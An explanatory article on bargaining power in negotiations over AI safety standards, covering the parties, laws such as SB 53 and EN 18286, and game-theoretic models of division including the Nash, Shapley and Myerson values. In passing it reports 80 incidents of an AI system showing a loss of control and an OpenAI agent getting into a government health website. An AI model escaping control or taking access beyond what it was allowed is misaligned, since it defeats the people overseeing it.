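# Bargaining power in negotiations over shared AI safety standards

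## The parties, the standards and the meaning of bargaining power

When AI developers, regulators, states and others negotiate shared safety standards for advanced AI systems, a party's bargaining power is the extent to which it gets its way. Most of these parties negotiate because they expect to be better off with some common rule than with none. But they want different rules, and some cannot talk to each other directly for legal or political reasons. Game theorists have studied how parties divide a joint gain since about 1950, and how the division depends on who can talk to whom since the 1970s. Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from their models.

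### What a standard can be

A shared AI safety standard is a rule that several parties follow when they build or oversee frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It may be a testing method or a risk threshold, which is a level of capability at which extra safeguards are required. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers procedures for testing whether a model has capabilities that could endanger the public, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used such risk thresholds.

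Other standards concern what outsiders know about a company's internal work. An audit rule sets who checks a developer's safety work and how often. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, Illinois was the first US state to require third-party audits, and Tam, in *United States*, dates the first of these yearly audits to 2028. An incident-reporting rule specifies which failures a developer must disclose, to whom and how fast. Incident-reporting rules are the easiest to picture as a subject of bargaining because so much depends on one number, the deadline. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, give the deadline for most serious incidents as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, while the EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm.

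The same rule can also bind companies with very different force. A voluntary commitment binds a company only through its reputation and its word. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and reports that negotiations began only two months earlier. The wording helps explain the speed, since it calls for developers and deployers to bear "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" without specifying the proportion. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles were not designed to shape future regulation. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026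 is also voluntary, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

A technical standard is a specification that a standards organisation publishes and that anyone may adopt. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted one for AI, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the EU's AI Act. Companies have a legal incentive to follow it. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. For EN 18286, that step took effect on 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon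 Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which means the authorities start from the assumption that it meets the Act's quality-management duties.

A legal requirement applies whether or not the company agrees. California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, with heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

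The three overlap. SB 53 obliges each large developer to publish its own safety framework, and Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in it then become legally binding, so a company writes part of the law that it must obey. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute is drawing up best practice with industry. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not want to impose requirements but expects that the work could later inform formal standards. A party that shapes a text while it is still voluntary may therefore also be shaping a later legal rule, often against less opposition.

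### Who negotiates, and for what

Developers want rules that bind their rivals. In a post covered by People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued that common standards would keep developers who put safety first from losing ground to those who do not. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, and the two acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Developers fear a standard that slows them more than it slows others, or that forces them to reveal something valuable. They also care about who writes the standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, with the United States in the lead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a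 standards body of their own without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Chip and cloud companies sell what the developers need, and mostly want to keep selling it. A standard about testing puts little burden on Nvidia, which has signed both the Dumfries House Principles and the White House accord. Rules that work through the hardware affect chip companies more. The National reports opposition in the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, to a new measure against China's access to chips. For the companies that host models, the main question is how far a developer's duties extend to them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require security measures from the services that host and run AI models as well as from developers. Microsoft and Amazon are both hosts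 and developers, since they rent out computing power and also publish safety policies for their own models.

Regulators lack evidence that the companies hold, and they fear learning too little or too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that a regulator that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules, with companies disclosing their practices and government bodies checking their claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said 80 incidents had shown a loss of control.

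States want safety, a place in the industry and a say in the rules, but they weigh these aims differently. The US administration has favoured voluntary measures. Australia announced mandatory ones on 10 November 2026, the same day it released the findings of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Companies would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan as still lacking thresholds and a start date. Britain has far less computing power and far fewer developers than the United States or China. It has tried instead to take a central role in international discussions, and it wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing regulators.

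Auditors need access to the models they evaluate. OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access that could include unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company being examined chooses its examiners and decides what they see. Auditors who depend on that company's goodwill have reason to want a standard that guarantees access, and to fear one so weak that their approval means nothing.

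People also move between these camps. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. In the models below, each camp is a single party with fixed preferences, which is a simplification.

### Two parties and one gain

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including diplomacy between national AI projects. A party's bargaining power is the share of the joint gain it can expect, where the joint gain is everything an agreement makes available to divide. If the parties cannot pay each other, a party's bargaining power is how close the agreed standard is to the one it prefers.

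A party's disagreement point is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. A developer that keeps following its own safety policy while talks continue is at its disagreement point. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation, either to deal with another partner or to act alone. If the developer leaves the talks and joins a group of companies with a different standard, it has taken an outside option.

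Parties who all prefer a deal can still find it hard to make one because they disagree about which deal to make. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, uses the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends would each rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Two developers are in the same position if one prefers a 15-day reporting deadline and the other a 72-hour one, but both would rather share either deadline than have none in common.

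The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950 for cases where the parties can choose among many possible divisions. For each possible agreement, take what each party would gain over its disagreement payoff and multiply the two gains. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the largest product. Suppose developers X and Y can produce 100 by agreeing on a standard (the units stand for whatever they value, such as avoided accidents or money saved on duplicate tests). Without agreement X gets 20 and Y gets 0. If X receives x, Y receives 100 − x, and the quantity to maximise is

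(x − 20) × (100 − x).

The product peaks at x = 60, where it is 40 × 40 = 1,600. An even split gives 30 × 50 = 1,500, and so does a split of 70 to 30. The solution is therefore 60 for X and 40 for Y. We can also find it by giving each party its disagreement payoff and splitting the remaining 80 equally, so that X gets 20 + 40 and Y gets 0 + 40.

In this second route, X's power comes from what each side would get without a deal. Each extra unit X could get without one raises its payoff in the deal by half a unit. Lowering Y's fallback by a unit has the same effect, so if Y would lose 20 without a deal, X's payoff rises from 60 to 70. Regulators often lower companies' fallbacks, for example by threatening fines or by sending more requests for information to companies that decline to sign a code.

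Nash showed that only the product rule meets four conditions: the parties leave no gain unclaimed; parties in identical positions get the same; the result does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains; and removing agreements they would not have chosen anyway does not change it. Real negotiators may not accept all four. Torges stresses that two parties can each follow a reasonable rule and still deadlock, because one rule favours the largest total and another the most equal shares. He cites experiments in which one person proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Mean offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. The Nash solution is best read as a benchmark for parties who share a notion of a fair deal.

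It also leaves out the haggling itself. The economist Ariel Rubinstein put that back in 1982. In Rubinstein's model one party proposes a split, the other accepts or makes a counter-offer a round later, and so on without limit. Delay costs something. Say X values 100 in the next round at 90 today, while Y, who is in more of a hurry, values it at only 80, and neither gets anything until they agree. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If X keeps p whenever X proposes and Y keeps q whenever Y proposes, then

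100 − p = 0.8q and 100 − q = 0.9p.

Solving the pair gives p ≈ 71 and q ≈ 36. So the patient X gets about 71 if it makes the first offer and about 64 if Y does, and in both cases the other party accepts at once. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first shrinks and X's payoff approaches about 68. With equal patience it approaches 50, which is also the Nash solution when both disagreement payoffs are zero.

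Patience in this sense depends on what a party loses while the talks go on and has little to do with temperament. A developer that has halted training until a standard is in place loses ground to its competitors every week. A company that would rather avoid the duties may lose nothing from delay, or even gain. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 so that the supporting standards could be ready. The slow drafting thus gave extra time to any company that did not want those rules.

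Alternating offers also show why the disagreement point and the outside option need separate names. If the parties are again equally patient and X receives a stream of benefits worth 20 for as long as the talks stay open, the split is 60 to 40, as before. If X could instead get 20 only by leaving the talks for good, the split stays at 50 to 50, because Y knows that X would not give up 50 to get 20. An outside option changes the split only when it is worth more than the deal on offer. If X's were worth 60, Y would have to concede 60.

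Both models assume that the parties end up with compatible demands. DiGiovanni's model, in which AI agents bargain with each other, drops this assumption. One side may commit to 50% and the other to 70%, and both then fall back on their outside options. Commitment can also lead to agreement if one side moves first and the other can see it. In Torges's example, if one friend visibly buys a ticket for Bach, the other will go too. Something similar happened among US states when California legislated first and New York and Illinois built on its framework, though New York chose a shorter reporting deadline.

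### Three parties: the running example

When three or more parties negotiate, some may agree without the rest, so it is not enough to know what happens if everyone agrees and if nobody does. Game theorists therefore list every possible coalition, meaning a group of parties that can act on an agreement among themselves, and the joint gain its members could secure without the other parties. Three parties can form seven coalitions, counting each party alone as one.

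A single number can describe what a coalition can gain only if utility is transferable, meaning that the parties can move gains between them one for one, as with money. A coalition worth 30 can then split that gain in any way, such as 15 and 15 or 29 and 1. Part of the transfer may be a side payment, which is something of value that a party receives for its consent, separate from the content of the standard.

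The following sections use an example with two rival developers, A and C, in different countries, and a party B that both can talk to. B might be the government of a third country, or a standards body with members from both sides. The numbers are invented to make the calculations easy.

| Coalition | Joint gain |
|---|---|
| A alone, B alone or C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 30 |
| B and C | 30 |
| A and C | 30 |
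| A, B and C | 120 |

A standard that only two of the three parties adopt has some value, since those two can pool their test results or warn each other of incidents. A standard that all three adopt is worth far more, because neither developer has to worry that the other is skimping on safety. Whichever party joins last adds 90 to the standard's value.

The table gives what each coalition could gain but not whether its members can negotiate. The communication network adds this by linking the parties who can negotiate directly. Here the links are A–B and B–C. A and C would gain 30 from a pact of their own but cannot arrange one, because they can communicate only through B, the intermediary. B differs from A and C only in its position in the network, so a rule based on the table alone that divides the whole 120 and treats identical parties alike would give each party 40.

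## How a missing link changes each party's share: the Myerson value

The split of 40 each does not reflect that A and C cannot talk to each other. Calculating how much this lowers their shares and raises B's requires a rule for dividing a gain among three or more parties and a way to include the communication network. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, and Roger Myerson added the network in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977).

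### The Shapley value

Suppose the parties join the agreement one at a time, and each receives whatever it adds to the joint gain. If all three links are open and the order is A, B, C, then A adds nothing, B raises the joint gain from 0 to 30, and C raises it from 30 to 120, so C receives 90. C gets this much only because it came last, so Shapley averaged over every possible order. Each party comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two, so its average is (0 + 0 + 30 + 30 + 90 + 90) / 6 = 40.

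In general, the Shapley value of party i is the sum, over every coalition S that does not include i, of

[s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the joint gain that S can secure, s is the number of its members and n is the number of parties. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three parties it is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving second after one particular party, and 1/3 for arriving last.

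The random orders are a way to count how much difference a party makes to each group it might join, although real negotiators do not join in random order. A party that the others can easily do without makes little difference to most groups. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (Kishishita, 2026) uses the average this way, to measure how much leverage a political party can expect when governments form by coalition.

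### Taking out the link between A and C

Myerson changed the table of joint gains before taking the average. A coalition keeps its full joint gain if its members can all reach each other, directly or through other members. If the network splits a coalition into separate groups, the coalition is worth only the sum of what those groups can gain on their own. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this reduced table.

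Removing the A–C link changes only the value of the coalition of A and C, which falls from 30 to 0 because each is worth 0 alone. The other two pairs are still worth 30 each, and all three parties together are still worth 120, because A and C can deal with each other through B.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 0 | 90 |
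| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 50 | 35 |

B's extra 10 comes from the two orders in which it arrives last. With every link open, A and C would already have made a pact worth 30, and B would add the remaining 90. Without the link between A and C, they have nothing until B arrives, so B adds the whole 120.

Suppose B and C then stop talking as well. C can no longer take part in anything, and the three parties together are worth only the 30 that A and B can produce. A and B get 15 each and C gets 0. Of the 90 lost, B and C each lose 35 and A loses 20, even though A's own contacts have not changed. A developer that depends on an intermediary therefore has a stake in how well the intermediary gets on with everybody else.

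### Why two conditions leave only one rule

Myerson justified averaging over orders by proving that it is the only rule for dividing gains that meets two conditions, or axioms, that such a rule might be expected to meet. *Component efficiency* means that each connected group divides among its members exactly what the group can gain. *Fairness* means that removing a link changes the payoffs of the two parties it connects by the same amount.

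The numbers above satisfy fairness. Removing the A–C link lowers A's and C's payoffs by 5 each, and then removing the B–C link lowers B's and C's payoffs by 35 each. The example also shows why no other rule would satisfy both component efficiency and fairness. With no links, everyone gets 0. If A and B then form a link, component efficiency gives them 30 to share, and fairness requires their payoffs to rise equally from 0, so they get 15 each. B and C would likewise get 15 each if theirs were the only link.

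Now suppose both links are open, and call the payoffs a, b and c. Removing the B–C link would reduce B's payoff to 15 and C's to 0, so fairness requires b − 15 = c. Likewise, removing the A–B link gives b − 15 = a. The three payoffs must add up to 120, so b = 50 and a = c = 35. If the A–C link is added, repeating the comparison for each link gives each party 40.

The argument works for groups of any size, as Huettner (2026) explains in *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities*. A connected group of k parties has k unknown payoffs. Component efficiency gives one equation, and any k − 1 links that connect the whole group give the other k − 1, so there can be at most one solution. A network with loops has extra links, and each adds another equation. The payoffs from Myerson's reduced table satisfy all of these equations.

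Opening a link can still hurt a party outside it. *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (Myerson, 1980) proves that the two parties who open a link never lose by it, provided that separate groups can always do at least as well together as apart, but this guarantee does not cover anyone else. The paper also extends the rule to parties who cannot make side payments. When A and C open a link, B loses 10 although the total stays at 120, so an intermediary can have a reason to keep the others apart even when direct talks between them would not harm the standard.

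### What the position in the middle is worth

How much B gains depends on what A and C could have done without it. Suppose that any two parties can gain p together and that all three can gain T. With every link open, each gets T/3. Removing the A–C link lowers the entry for A and C from p to 0. This matters to A only in the order C, A, B, where A used to add p on joining C and now adds nothing, so A's average falls by p/6. C loses p/6 because of the order A, C, B. B arrives after both of them in two orders out of six and adds p more in each, so its average rises by p/3. The payoffs become

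A and C: T/3 − p/6 each; B: T/3 + p/3.

With T = 120 and p = 30, this gives 35, 50 and 35 again. The size of the shift depends only on the value of the pact that A and C would have made on their own. It does not depend on T, or on what B could gain with A or with C, since those entries in the table stay the same.

Some standards work only if everyone joins. If the leading developers agree to hold back a dangerous capability and one of them stays out, the others may fall behind without any benefit. In the extreme case, an agreement between only two parties is worth nothing (p = 0), and each of the three gets T/3 whether or not A and C can talk directly. B gains no bargaining power from being able to block the agreement by refusing to pass messages, because any of the three can already block it by refusing to sign.

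Other standards are useful as soon as two parties adopt them, as in the running example, and the party in the middle then gets a larger share than the other two. If the total stays at 120 but a linked pair gains 60 instead of 30, the middle party gets 60 and the others get 30 each. If a linked pair can achieve the full 120 by itself, the middle party gets 80 and the others get 20 each.

A parliament in which any two of three parties have a majority has the same structure as that last case. In Kishishita's model, two parties can talk directly only if their programmes are close enough, though a party between them may mediate. If the two parties at the extremes cannot talk directly, each one's share of power falls from a third to a sixth, and the middle party's share rises to two-thirds. Kishishita assumes that parties choose their programmes only to maximise their Myerson values, and finds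 that they may move towards the centre when communication is harder, because a party too far from the others loses its links. Developers and states might similarly soften their demands to stay in a conversation, although, unlike the parties in the model, they care about the content of a safety standard.

An intermediary can profit even if it contributes nothing except the connection. *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Leipzig, describes two people who own a left glove and a right glove and can trade only through an agent. The pair is worth 1, and the Myerson value gives the agent a third. If the owners could meet, they would get 1/2 each and the agent would get 0. Without that link, each owner gets 1/6 less and the agent gets 1/3. If two developers could negotiate only through a neutral secretariat, the same calculation would give the secretariat a third of everything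 the standard achieves. That is hard to believe if the developers could replace the secretariat, and the result depends on there being only one.

When a pair can achieve nearly as much as all three, the larger agreement may never happen. Aumann and Myerson (2003), in *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions*, describe a case where any two parties can gain 60 and all three can gain 72. They expect two parties who meet by chance to take 30 each immediately and leave the third out. If the two invited the third, all three would be in the same position and get 24 each. Once the third party joins the negotiations, the first two can't count on it accepting 4 and leaving them 68 to share.

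Suppose A and B have a pact and B opens a link to C. The Myerson value is then 44 for B and 14 each for A and C. But A and C can raise their payoffs to 24 each by opening a link of their own, which reduces B's payoff to 24. If B expects this, it will not link to C and will keep the 30 it gets from its pact with A.

Two parties do better by shutting out the third when p/2 is greater than T/3, meaning that a pair can capture more than two-thirds of the full gain. With a total of 120, the threshold is 80, far above the 30 in the running example. Whether a two-party standard will grow into a general one therefore depends partly on how much value the third party adds. If C adds most of the value, A and B have a strong reason to bring it in.

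### Reaching the same shares through two-party talks

None of this describes a negotiation, but Navarro and Perea's *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* constructs one that ends at Myerson's payoffs even though each party pursues only its own interest. The parties negotiate in pairs, one link at a time. The two parties at a link bargain over the difference between their final payoffs. For example, B might demand a payoff 15 higher than A's. The talks at each link go as follows.

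1. Both parties name a price at the same time, and whoever names the higher one becomes the proposer.
2. The proposer offers a difference in final payoffs, which the other party can only accept or refuse.
3. If the other party accepts, the difference binds them both and the talks move on to the next link.
4. If it refuses, the proposer pays the price it named, that link closes for good, and the whole procedure starts again on what remains of the network.

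The talks end when the two parties on every remaining link have agreed on the difference between their shares. Each connected group then divides its joint gain in the only way that matches those differences.

In the running example, suppose A and B negotiate first and agree that B will get 15 more than A. Then B and C negotiate. If they fail to agree, B gets only 15, from its link with A, and C gets nothing. If they agree, there is 120 to divide, and A still gets 15 less than B.

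B and C each name a price of 35. Whoever responds could refuse and collect 35 on top of its fallback, for a total of 50 for B or 35 for C. The proposer offers a difference of 15, which gives the other party exactly as much as refusing would, so the other party accepts and nobody pays a price. A receives the remaining 35. Neither B nor C has a better bid. If C bid 40 and won, it would have to leave B with 55 and would keep only 25. If C bid 30, B could win with 31, give C 31 and keep 52.

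The result requires two conditions. First, the network must have no cycles, so only one path runs between any two parties. This is true of a line from A through B to C but not of a triangle. Second, the joint gains must be strictly convex, meaning a party adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one. In the running example, a party adds 0 by itself, 30 when it joins one other party and 90 when it joins two.

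Under convexity, every party loses when any link breaks, even a link between two others. Aumann and Myerson's numbers are not convex, since a second party adds 60 and a third only 12. If A is linked only to B, and B is also linked to C, A gets 14 under the Myerson value, but it would get 30 if the link between B and C broke. A then has a reason to want their talks to collapse, and the proof no longer holds. A standard is likely to be convex if developers can relax only when the last rival has signed, but not if most of its benefit comes from the two largest companies.

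Navarro and Perea's parties reach equal gains without caring about fairness, which supports the axiom and gives the Myerson value some support as a prediction. But this result depends a good deal on the bidding, which gives both sides of a link the same means of making refusal expensive. If B could always make the final offer and owed nothing when C refused, B could push C down to its fallback of 0. The parties must also know all the joint gains in advance, and a single refusal closes a channel permanently, whereas diplomats who walk out usually come back.

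### Would strong parties accept equal gains?

Myerson presents fairness partly as common sense, since people often argue that two parties should gain equally from working together, compared with what each would have had otherwise. He also presents it partly as a fact about bargaining, and points to theoretical reasons for expecting negotiators to be guided by this idea. The only experimental support he cites for this is one study by Nydegger and Owen. Others treat the axiom more openly as a norm. Béal, Casajus and Huettner (2015), in *Efficient extensions of the Myerson value*, call it "a natural principle of distributive justice".

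A more hard-headed reading replaces fairness with a condition on threats. If a party dissatisfied with its payoff threatens to withdraw from all its links, the other party can answer that its own withdrawal would hurt just as much. Huettner traces this reading to a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein. The condition is known as balanced contributions, and in Myerson's setting it leads to the same payoffs as fairness. When A and C have no link, B's withdrawal would take A from 35 to 0 and A's withdrawal would take B from 50 to 15, so each can lower the other's payoff by 35. Even A and C can each lower the other's payoff by 20. B's 50 is therefore compatible with a balance of threats, and a party need not be generous to accept these payoffs.

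The balance depends on what the parties would get after a withdrawal, and Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, calls the fairness axiom "fundamentally flawed" on this point. In Jackson's example with three parties, there is value in a link between 1 and 2 or in a link between 2 and 3, but not in both at once. If the only link is between 1 and 2, fairness makes them split its value equally, even though party 2 could have linked with party 3 instead and party 1 had no other possible partner.

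The same complaint applies to the 15 each that A and B receive when theirs is the only link. B might not settle for half if it could still reopen talks with C. This matters even if B and C never fall out, because the division of 35, 50 and 35 is calculated from those payoffs of 15. But the effect is modest in this example. If B could take 20 of the 30 in either two-party pact, and both parties to the second link still gained equally from it, B's payoff in the full agreement would rise from 50 to about 53.

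Jackson's other point, that the Myerson value takes the network as given, is more serious for anyone using the model. Jackson proposes rules that also count the links the parties could have opened. If A and C are unconnected only because nobody has arranged a meeting, Jackson's player-based rule gives 40 to each party, as though the link already existed. If a link between them could produce nothing, the rule gives 35, 50 and 35, the same as the Myerson value. B's advantage therefore depends on what keeps A and C apart. It may last for years if the law prohibits a direct link, but it should be worth little if A and C go through B only out of habit and could easily open a direct link.

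Strong parties can also leave with a partner. Jackson points out that Myerson's payoffs can give two parties less in total than they could get by themselves. When A and C have no link, A and B together receive 2T/3 + p/6, which is less than p if a pair can capture more than four-fifths of the full gain. In the running example, A and B receive 85 and could get only 30 by leaving, so they would not gain from it. In Aumann and Myerson's case, they receive 58 and could get 60 by leaving.

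Requiring equal gains also assumes a common scale. Money provides one, but it is much less clear how to compare a government's gain in security with a company's gain in market share. Myerson therefore also allows weights, so that a link must give the two parties it connects equal *weighted* gains, and each set of weights again yields exactly one rule. Weights could also represent a difference in strength. If A is patient enough to take two-thirds of whatever a link with B produces, their two-party pact splits 20 to 10 instead of 15 to 15. The network does not determine the weights, so anyone who uses them has to estimate them from something else, such as how much delay hurts each side.

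Component efficiency may be a more doubtful axiom than fairness. It reduces C's payoff to 0 when C loses its last link, because it assumes that parties who cannot communicate cannot cooperate. But a developer can follow a published standard without speaking to the people who wrote it. Béal and colleagues study a rule for situations in which links affect bargaining but cooperation does not require them. The rule starts from the Myerson value and divides equally any gain that would otherwise be lost to missing links. With only A and B talking, that gain is 90, so each party receives another 30 and the payoffs are 45, 45 and 30. C therefore loses 5 compared with its payoff when B was talking to both, whereas under the Myerson value it would lose all 35.

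Both rules assume that an agreement doesn't affect parties outside it. This is doubtful for safety, since a developer that signs nothing may still benefit if its rivals have fewer accidents. With such spillovers, fairness and balanced contributions no longer lead to the same shares. In Huettner's example, a third party receives a dollar whenever two others have a link, and nothing else has any value. If the third party then opens a link with one of them, it keeps the whole dollar under fairness, because cutting the new link would not stop the payment. Under balanced contributions, each of the three parties gets a third of the dollar, because the new partner could stop the payment by cutting all its links.

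## Bargaining pair by pair: many contacts, relayed messages and rival partners

The Myerson value starts from what each group of parties could gain together. Other models of bargaining in networks start from an offer that one party makes to another, and each party's power depends on who can approach whom and what happens if an offer is refused. In the versions below, any two parties who reach an agreement have 100 to divide, and a three-way agreement no longer brings a larger gain. A, B and C still form a line with B in the middle. B can expect between 42 and 100, depending on the rules.

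### Offers to direct contacts only

*Bargaining power in communication networks* (Calvó-Armengol, 2001) has the simplest rules. Each party is equally likely to make the first offer. The proposer picks one of its direct contacts at random and proposes a division of the 100. If the contact accepts, the game ends and everyone else gets nothing. If the contact refuses, it makes the next round's offer to one of its own contacts, again picked at random.

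A refusal costs a round of delay, so two equally patient parties split the deal almost equally, as in Rubinstein's model. The network has no effect on this split. B might threaten to leave A for C, but C would bargain just as hard as A does, so A has no reason to concede anything. Where the network does matter is in deciding who takes part in the deal at all. With very patient parties, the share of the 100 that party i can expect is half the probability that it ends up in the deal:

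(1 + the sum of 1/d over i's contacts) / 2n,

where n is the number of parties and d is the number of links that the contact in question has. The 1 in the bracket reflects i's own chance of making the first offer, and each 1/d is the chance that a contact, if it makes the first offer, will pick i.

On the line, A's only contact is B, which has two links, so A expects (1 + 1/2)/6, or 25%. B's two contacts have one link each, so B expects (1 + 1 + 1)/6, or 50%. B takes part in every possible deal and gets half of it, while A and C each take part in half of the deals.

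A contact is therefore worth more when it has fewer other partners. If A and C open a link, B still has the same two contacts, but each of them now approaches B only half the time. B's share falls from 50% to 33%, and the shares of A and C rise to 33% each.

B's advantage also depends on what happens after a refusal. *Lecture 18*, from an MIT course on networks (Wolitzky, 2022), contrasts alternating offers with an ultimatum, where a refusal ends the talks and both sides get nothing. An ultimatum lets the proposer keep practically everything. In Calvó-Armengol's network, each party is equally likely to be the proposer, so with ultimatums each would expect a third, whatever its position. Having many parties approach you helps only if you can refuse an offer and then make your own.

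The closest case among AI standards is a first bilateral deal that settles the matter for everyone. Two parties might agree on a method for testing models and write it to suit themselves, and the others then adopt the text unchanged. They may still benefit from the method, but they had no say in it. If a third party can reopen the text, the game does not end at the first deal, and the 50% for B no longer follows.

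### Reaching others through an intermediary

In Calvó-Armengol's model, A and C can never make a deal with each other. *Bargaining in Global Communication Networks* (Pelliccia, 2015) lets parties reach each other through intermediaries. As in Calvó-Armengol's model, the first proposer is chosen at random, a refusal is followed by a counter-offer, and bargaining ends at the first deal. The proposer picks any other party as its destination and takes the shortest route there. It is equally likely to end up bargaining with each party along the route, including the destination.

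Pelliccia compares this to a journey on which someone along the road may stop the traveller and demand a share. In another of the paper's examples, a researcher is looking for a co-author in a different department, and the colleague who was supposed to introduce them may end up joining the project instead.

When A makes the first offer, it approaches B half the time and C the other half, but B intercepts half of the approaches to C. A therefore bargains with B three-quarters of the time and with C one-quarter of the time. Likewise, when C makes the first offer, it bargains with B three-quarters of the time and with A one-quarter. B approaches A and C equally often. Averaged over the three proposers, B takes part in 5/6 of the deals and A and C in 7/12 each. Very patient parties again split every deal equally, so B expects about 42% and the other two about 29% each.

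B thus gets less than in Calvó-Armengol's model, even though it now relays messages, because A and C make a deal with each other a sixth of the time and B receives nothing from those deals. B profits only from the approaches it diverts to itself. Under these rules, a government that passed on every proposal between two developers would gain nothing from doing so, which makes Pelliccia's intermediary more of a competitor than a mediator.

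These percentages equal the Myerson shares from the running example only because of the numbers chosen. If a pair could gain 60 rather than 30 in that example, the Myerson shares would match Calvó-Armengol's result instead. Neither single-deal model has a three-party gain that could be varied.

In larger networks, a party gains under Pelliccia's rules by being on the routes that connect other parties, which may have little to do with how many contacts it has. The paper's example is the network of marriages between the leading families of Florence in the 1430s. The Medici had only somewhat more marriage ties than the Guadagni, but families from different factions often had to go through the Medici to reach each other. Pelliccia's scores for the two families imply that the Medici could expect to get about 1.7 times as much as the Guadagni.

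An intermediary might also take a cut of a deal that passes through it, rather than make a deal of its own. In Wolitzky's version, A owns something worth 100 to C but can reach C only if B buys it and sells it on. In each sale, the buyer and seller split equally what the buyer can get from the item. C pays B 50, and B, which expects to receive that 50, pays A 25. So A and B make 25 each and C makes 50.

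B does no better than A here, because it has already paid A by the time it faces C and cannot use that payment to argue for a higher price. Wolitzky cites some support for this pattern from a study of bribes that truckers paid at checkpoints in Aceh, Indonesia. A government that makes concessions to one developer to have something to bring to the other would be in a similarly weak position. It would do better to keep both sets of terms open until it could settle them together.

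### When new parties keep arriving

In both of the models with a single deal, B's position brings it more deals but no better terms. *Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (Manea, 2011) presents a model in which the terms themselves differ with position. In each round, one link is picked at random, and one of the two parties it connects makes an offer. If the other accepts, both leave with what they agreed and newcomers take over their positions in the network, so the bargaining never ends. If the other refuses, both stay and wait until they are picked again.

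On the line A–B–C, very patient parties divide every deal so that B gets 67 and its partner gets 33. The split depends on what a party gains by proposing. A proposer only has to offer the other party what that party could expect by waiting, and it keeps the rest. Its gain over waiting is therefore 100 minus the sum of what the two parties could expect by waiting, which is the same whether A proposes to B or B proposes to A.

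Manea proves that a party's expected payoff is the sum of the bonuses it can expect, allowing for delay. A collects bonuses on one link and C on the other. B collects them on both links and proposes as often as its partner on each, so its payoff equals A's and C's combined. When delay barely reduces the value of a payoff, the payoffs of two parties who make a deal must also add up to 100. The only payoffs that meet both conditions are about 33 each for A and C and about 67 for B. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value in each round of delay, the results are only slightly lower, at about 32 each for A and C and 65 for B.

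A can keep B from getting everything by waiting, because when B makes a deal with C, a new party takes B's place and A gets another chance. A related model by Abreu and Manea uses the same random meetings but has no newcomers, so A risks being left with no partner if B agrees with C. With the same loss of a tenth per round, B can expect about 85, and A and C about 8 each. As the parties become more patient, B's payoff approaches 100.

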